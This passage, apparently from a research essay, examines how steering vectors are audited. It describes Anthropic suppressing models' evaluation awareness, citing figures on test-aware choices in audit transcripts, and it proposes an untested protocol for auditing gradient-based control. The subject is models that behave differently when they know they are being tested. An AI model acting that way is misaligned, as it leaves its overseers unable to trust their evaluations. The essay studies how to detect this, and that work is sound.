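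With eight or ten values, uncorrected steering raised the other values more than the target, and the correction reversed this. The gains were smaller on other models, at 2.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B. The net effect on Llama-3.1-8B reached 3.4 points. Simply instructing the small Llama model to emphasise a value produced a net effect of 16.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from that of corrected steering.

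### How Anthropic uses steering in audits

Auditors can also use steering themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes steering Mythos 5 against *grader awareness*, its recognition that something is scoring its work. This changed how the model communicated in coding environments. The section on the reliability of the alignment assessment covers inhibiting the model's internal representations of *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition may expose how it would behave otherwise.

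Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, from September, also includes an analysis of model internals under the reliability of the assessment, but none of its section headings mentions steering. In November, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic's investigators had linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice or action in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These readouts don't show what the model would have done without that awareness, but rerunning the same scenarios with steering could help to estimate it.

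Such an experiment would need controls like those of Luo and colleagues. If a model behaves worse after an auditor suppresses its evaluation awareness, the suppression may have exposed its usual behaviour, or the vector may have disrupted the model or weakened refusal. Comparison directions with the same off-target KL would help to rule out general disruption, and checking the vector's overlap with the refusal direction would help to rule out weakened refusal.

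Before outsiders can check steering in a released product, they have to know about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the first version of the June card, in which Anthropic announced safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. The safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness through methods that included steering vectors, and they would "not be visible to the user". A user who received a poor answer could not have told whether the model had failed or a safeguard had limited it. After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, and flagged requests now go visibly to a different model.

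### Extending the audit to gradient-based control

Luo and colleagues audited only fixed directions. Gradient-based control instead uses a rule that maps each activation h to a change Δ(h). Their protocol has to be adapted because there is no single v to compare with others, and the audit has to examine the whole rule. The adaptation proposed below is untested.

1. *Freeze the procedure.* The operator fixes the classifier, objective, step schedule, layers and gate before the test, and logs Δ(h) and the objective's value at every step.
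2. *Match the dose on two sets of prompts.* The auditor scales each procedure to the same off-target KL on neutral prompts, then also matches the KL on the test prompts. Neutral prompts alone would be misleading for a method with a gate like COBRAS's, which may switch off on all of them and push hard everywhere else.
3. *Rotate the changes.* As a random control, the auditor applies QΔ(h) in place of Δ(h), where Q is a random rotation that stays the same throughout a run. Relative to Δ(h), this keeps the length of each change and the angles between changes but removes their relation to the concept.
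4. *Swap the classifier.* For a stronger control, the auditor retrains the classifier after exchanging the labels in exactly half of the pairs. A network that memorises random labels may have erratic gradients, so the auditor should also include classifiers for unrelated real concepts with similar accuracy. For every control, the report should give the average cosine between its changes and the original ones.
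5. *Average the changes.* The auditor computes the mean of Δ(h) over a separate set of prompts and applies it as a fixed vector at the same dose. If it works as well, the input-dependent gradient has added cost and made the audit harder without improving control.
6. *Test behaviour without the classifier.* The auditor reverses every change, tests users who are right as well as users who are wrong, and checks refusal and other values. People rate a sample of the text. If the objective's value rises and their ratings don't, the procedure is exploiting its classifier.
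7. *Calibrate the test.* The auditor mixes the real changes with rotated ones in known proportions to find the smallest share of real signal that the comparison can detect. Otherwise a failure could mean only that the test was too weak.

The fifth step would be the cheapest place to start, since it needs no new classifier and only one extra set of runs.
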